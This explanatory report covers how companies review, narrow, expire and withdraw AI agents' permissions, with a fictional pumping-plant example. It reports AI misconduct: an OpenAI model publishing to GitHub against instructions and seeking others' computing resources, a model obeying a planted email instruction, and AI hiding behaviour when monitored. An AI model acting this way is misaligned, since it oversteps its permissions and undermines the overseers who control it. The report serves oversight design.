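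NIST developed the categories from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a literature review. The workshops included 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the researchers classified excerpts from 87 papers in the same way. This method works well for collecting problems but not for measuring how common they are, because NIST chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops. The literature search ended in June 2025, before many of today's agents existed.

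Rao and colleagues found a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants asked how to detect a stale model and what to do about an anomaly once they find one. Some of the literature warns that an AI system may hide undesirable behaviour when monitored. There is also no agreement on who should monitor, how often, or how to divide the work between software and people. A company that follows the eight steps therefore has to choose its own tests and limits, and should write down its reasons so the next reviewers can question them.

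Human factors are a particular weakness. They made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. The participants wanted to know how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a system. A company can partly answer this for its own staff by planting errors and running takeover drills.

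### A made-up review record

The following record fits on one page. The plant, the people and all the figures are fictional.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and owner | Maintenance agent; head of maintenance |
| Reviewers | Electrical engineer from another department (lead), security engineer, night-shift operator |
| Period | 1 July to 29 September 2026: 2,600 actions, including 520 proposed pump settings |
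| Changes | New model version in August, reviewed a week later. Purchasing software now reads the work orders, which nobody had reported |
| Permissions | 24 granted, 17 used, 2 never approved |
| Data | No new sources; all five tests repeated for supplier emails only |
| Action logs | 2 errors in 100 randomly chosen ordinary actions; 3 in 39 abnormal cases |
| Refused and reversed actions | 8 proposals refused as wrong; 4 settings reversed, 2 of them because they were wrong |
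| Tests | 58 of 60 ordinary cases passed (last time 59); 33 of 40 abnormal cases passed (last time 36) |
| Supervision | 9 of 12 planted errors caught; all 3 misses in the last two hours of a shift |
| Fallback | Day shift took over in 14 minutes, night shift in 27; limit 20 |
| Compliance and outside effects | Vendor's terms unchanged; no complaints about water pressure |
| Decision | An engineer continues to approve every setting. Withdraw the 2 unapproved permissions. Use conventional automatic control at night until the night shift passes a drill |
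| Signed | Lead reviewer and plant manager, 6 October 2026 |
| Next review | 5 January 2027, or earlier after a triggering event |

The managers had hoped to drop the approval requirement within the narrow band, but the reviewers kept it. Although the engineers missed three errors, which means approval protects the pumps less than everybody had assumed, they stopped eight wrong settings that would otherwise have gone straight to the controllers. The agent also did slightly worse on abnormal cases than last time.

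## What should change after a review?

Reviewers choose from four outcomes and can pick a different one for each permission, as they did in the October review of the pumping-plant agent. The rules below combine official advice with published proposals, and no law requires them.

| Outcome | When to choose it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | No task needs the permission, nobody owns the agent, or no limit would make the possible harm acceptable | Removes the permission and uses the fallback |
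| Narrow | Results are worse than a limit set beforehand, the permission is wider than its task, or supervision or the fallback failed a test | Cuts the range, hours or equipment, or adds an approval |
| Keep | The task still needs the permission, and recent results are within the limits | Renews it until a stated date |
| Widen | The evidence covers the new action, people can supervise it, and the fallback works | Grants one step, for a trial period |

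For each permission, reviewers should start at the top of the table and stop at the first row that applies. Otherwise, an agent's good results could lead them to overlook that it doesn't need the permission. Missing evidence never justifies widening a permission. If the logs for a quarter are lost, the plant might still let the agent open work orders, but it should require approval for anything that could damage a pump.

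Reviewers also need a reason to keep a permission. An agent's authority can become inappropriate even if the agent hasn't changed, as *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also points out, so being the same as last quarter is not a sufficient reason.

Narrowing an AI's latitude can be a mild change. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that share work with AI, includes an invented example in which a team's spot checks miss a faulty software test written by AI. The team raises the share of tests it checks from 15% to 25% but keeps the AI's autonomy level for testing the same. It also moves the AI's work on user documentation to the lowest level, because those drafts needed heavy revision.

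### Why reducing latitude should be easier than extending it

*HAIF* makes promotion slow and demotion fast. An AI system must spend at least three work cycles at the lowest of four levels before it can move up, then five at the next and eight at the one after that. With the two-week cycles used in the example, reaching the top would take at least 32 weeks. A single critical error demotes the system immediately, as do two cycles in a row with too many errors. Any team member can also trigger a demotion without formal approval. According to the framework, people need an easy way to reverse delegation because pressure to deliver keeps increasing it.

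The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. Suppose the pumping-plant agent makes 40 settings a week without approval, an engineer checks them afterwards, and the plant restores the approval requirement after any week with three or more wrong settings. If the agent's usual error rate is 2% and its errors are independent, chance alone will trigger the requirement in about 5% of weeks, or two to three times a year. If the error rate rises to 6%, the plant will take a little over two weeks on average to restore the requirement.

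The plant could avoid nearly all the false alarms by waiting for three bad weeks in a row. But it would then take about 20 weeks on average to respond to the higher error rate, and the agent would make about 42 wrong settings in the extra time. A false alarm takes up about two hours of an engineer's time a week and causes some delay. The quick rule is better unless wrong settings do very little harm.

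Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a rule of this kind on 100 simulated runs. Their software scores an agent's readiness from its trust, stability and risk:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The agent's score corresponds to one of six levels of authority. The agent moves up a level only after three readings in a row that are clearly above the boundary, but it loses authority immediately if the score drops by more than 0.10 between two readings. This rule was compared with a symmetric one that requires three readings to move the agent either up or down.

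When conditions suddenly got worse, the fast rule cut the agent's authority immediately, and the symmetric rule cut it two readings later. Once conditions improved, the fast rule began restoring authority after about 11 readings, compared with about 17 for the symmetric rule, though more of the fast rule's increases came while trust was still low.

The fast rule did much worse when the decline was gradual. A typical fall of about 0.3, spread over 20 readings, is only 0.015 per reading, so the 0.10 trigger never fires and the agent keeps its authority however low the score gets. With declines lasting 5 to 20 readings, the agent had more authority than its score justified for 16 to 19 of the 20 readings in the bad period, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. A company therefore needs a fixed minimum score as well as a trigger for sudden drops. The minimum may well matter more, because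 drift at a plant is usually gradual.

Narrowing an AI system's latitude has drawbacks, though there is little evidence of how large they are. Output falls because work waits for approval or people have to do it themselves. Staff may also work around the restriction, for example by using an AI service through a personal account. In the example from *HAIF*, a developer skips the required review of an AI-generated file. The file happens to be correct, and the team discusses the breach without blaming anyone.

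If employees work around a restriction, the company can end up with less control than it had before, because the tool they switch to may keep no logs and send data anywhere. The company can make this less likely by explaining the restriction, offering an approved alternative and saying what would restore the old latitude. It should also check for unapproved tools in the following weeks.

### Grants that expire unless renewed

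If a permission has an end date, whoever wants to keep it has to justify renewing it, so its removal doesn't depend on someone noticing that it should go. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and expiry timers on anything one agent delegates to another.

Riskier permissions can expire sooner. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes that an extra permission last 60 minutes divided by its risk weight, so an agent could keep extra read permission for 60 minutes and extra write permission for 20. The system that issued the permission then revokes it, whether or not the agent cooperates. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent that passes a permission to another agent can make it expire sooner but not later. Otherwise, agents could keep a permission from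 expiring by passing it on.

In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much it could help to let permissions expire. They count one unit for every unnecessary permission an agent holds at each step of a task. Suppose a task has three steps: reading a file, changing a configuration and sending a message. An agent that gets all three permissions at the start holds two unnecessary ones at every step, for a total of 6 units. If it gets each permission when needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires after its step, the total is zero.

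Across 12 scripted workflows, the excess averaged 26. Granting permissions later reduced it to 13, but only expiry removed the permissions left over from earlier steps, which brought the average to 0. The researchers also tested a small language model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated email task that contained a planted instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The model sent that message in all nine runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three with expiring ones. It completed its real task in every run.

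The test covered one task and one small model, and the permission each step needed was known in advance. Yu and colleagues therefore call the result an upper limit on what expiry can achieve. A real system has to predict the permissions and, like Noyan's classifier, may withhold one that the task needs.

For permissions that last months, the main danger is that renewal becomes a formality. The company can require the owner to attach recent evidence to each renewal request. It should also choose what happens when a permission expires. An agent that was allowed to change pump settings can go back to needing approval, which is much safer than having it stop halfway through a job. The end date should fall on a working day, when somebody is there to deal with problems.

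### Reductions that need no meeting

Some reductions in an AI system's latitude can't wait for the next review meeting. CISA and its partners advise plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when an AI system's output falls below performance or safety limits, but their guidance gives no threshold values. They also advise plants to define safe operating bounds and to update their existing safety and incident procedures with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

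A plant has to turn this into a rule that a controller can apply. At the pumping plant, the rule might be that if water pressure stays outside its normal range for 30 seconds, the controllers ignore the agent and switch to conventional automatic control. The pressure reading should come from a sensor that the agent can't influence. The rule should also specify who may return control to the agent, because an agent that regains control as soon as the pressure recovers could cause the same problem again.

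Who or what takes over when the threshold is crossed matters as much as the threshold itself. Handing control at 3 a.m. to the night shift that failed its drill could cause the loss of pressure the threshold was meant to prevent.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes automatic demotion in a system that repairs network faults at a large cloud provider. If the system fails too often on one category of fault, it drops to a lower level of trust for that category only. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. Because each category has its own limit, the company can keep using the system on other faults when it does badly on one kind.

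Malik, who works on Azure networking at Microsoft, reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help and has had no critical incidents. But he doesn't report how often demotions occurred or whether they came in time, so these results are weak evidence for the demotion rule itself.

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026), a paper by two Intel researchers, proposes evidence gates for agents that write software. It defines five levels, from L0, where the agent only suggests code, to L4, where it can deploy code unattended. An agent has to meet measured standards to reach a level and automatically loses that level if its results get worse, for example if a model upgrade makes it hand back more unchecked work.

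One proposed standard for L3, where agents build on each other's work, requires that at least 95% of the tasks an agent marks as complete have been independently checked since the last edit. In 45 real sessions by one developer, the figure was 42%, so by this measure the agent fell well short of the standard. Khan and K S also estimate that 23.4% of the exchanges in which the agent edited code ended without such a check (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). With an interval that wide, a company that set its limit at 25% couldn't tell whether the agent had passed.

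Those sessions tested only the part of Soei that records what agents do. The part that would enforce the levels doesn't exist yet, so no agent has gained or lost a level under Soei. The recorder also logs that a check took place but not whether the code passed, so a failed test counts as proof. A company would have to fix this before using the gates, since an agent whose tests all failed could otherwise keep its level.

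### How OpenAI paused a model and restored limited access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real example of withdrawal and partial return. The company had let some staff use a new model that could work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that pre-release tests had not revealed. In one case, it was told to post results only to the company's internal chat, but it also published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

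OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes before restoring any of it:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It restored only limited internal access, under continued monitoring. When the account appeared several weeks later, in July 2026, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

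Replaying old failures was a sensible condition for the model's return, but OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind, so success on them is limited evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure. The model may also behave differently in a replay. OpenAI doesn't report how many cases it replayed or what share the safeguards caught, and it judged the severity of the misses itself. In one miss, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources, and another company might have judged that more serious.

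The case also shows that cautious safeguards can interrupt users unnecessarily. OpenAI says it made the first safeguards deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less, without weakening them. Starting strict and loosening later is safer than the reverse, because the company learns from unnecessary interruptions instead of from further incidents.

### What withdrawal leaves behind

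An OpenAI model published results from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly took the results down, but other people had already seen them. Six later record entries, including one by another company's AI model, cite the withdrawn post.

Withdrawing a permission stops new uses of it, but the effects of earlier uses may remain. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), information the agent has stored needs its own controls, and revoking a credential doesn't cancel a request another service has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that one credential may have been used to create another, which stays valid after the company revokes the original.

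Credentials also end up in session logs. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in the logs of 16 of their 45 sessions, partly because the agent repeated them in its own messages. Anyone who can read such a log may be able to use the credentials after the agent is gone.

| What remains | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Copied files | Find and delete the copies, and treat anything sent outside as disclosed |
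| Live credentials | Replace every key the agent could read, and revoke any that it created |
| Running jobs and queued commands | Cancel them in the system that carries them out, and record any whose outcome is unknown |
| Stored memory | Delete the entries based on the withdrawn data, including those in shared memory and backups |
| A model trained on the data | Retrain it without the data, or stop using it |

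The data is hardest to remove from the trained model, because what the model has learned is spread across millions or billions of numerical settings, with no single record to delete. The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, which is practical for the plant's small predictive model but usually far too expensive for a large language model.

Researchers have therefore developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. It is hard to prove that the information is gone. Some language models that seemed to have lost a text have produced it again after a little further training. Removing too much can also damage related knowledge that the company wants to keep. For now, a company shouldn't treat unlearning as equivalent to deletion.

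Keeping sensitive data out of training is much easier than removing it later. If an agent looks up maintenance records when it needs them, the plant can delete a record and then clear the agent's memory and logs. If a vendor has trained its model on the records, the vendor may only be able to promise to leave them out of the next version. Before granting access, the plant should therefore settle in the contract whether the vendor may train on its records.

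### The decision for the pumping-plant agent

In this invented example, the next review takes place on 5 January 2027. The night shift has passed an unannounced drill in 18 minutes. The agent's results on abnormal cases have recovered, and there were no serious failures in a replay of past emergencies or a test with real controllers. The reviewers can now grant part of the managers' request.

Until 6 April, the agent may change the settings of two pumps without approval, within the narrow band and in normal conditions. The controllers reject any value outside the band and any increase while the standby pump is out of service. An engineer checks each change by the next working day, which takes about 24 minutes a week for about eight changes. The agent still needs approval to change any setting on the other pumps.

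| Event | Immediate effect | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| A change that causes serious harm, or would have if nobody had stepped in | The trial ends and approval returns | A new review |
| Three wrong settings within four weeks | The trial ends and approval returns | A new review |
| A controller accepts a value outside the band | The agent loses its access to all controllers | The plant manager, after a repair and a new test |
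| A new model version or tool | Approval returns, and the count of clean settings restarts | A new review |
| Abnormal plant conditions | The agent only proposes settings | The shift supervisor, once conditions are normal |
| An operator asks for the trial to stop | Approval returns | The lead reviewer |
| 6 April 2027 | The permission expires and approval returns | The scheduled review |

The limit of three wrong settings is a fairly weak safeguard. An agent with a 2% error rate would reach it in about 3% of four-week periods, and one with a 6% error rate in only about 30%. The plant therefore relies more on the band, which limits the damage a wrong setting can do before an engineer sees it.

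Thirteen clean weeks would give the plant about 104 settings, enough to support a claim that the serious failure rate is below about 3%. That limit is far above the 1 in 1,000 the plant wants within the band. In April, the reviewers could renew the trial on the same two pumps, but they would need more evidence to extend it to the others.
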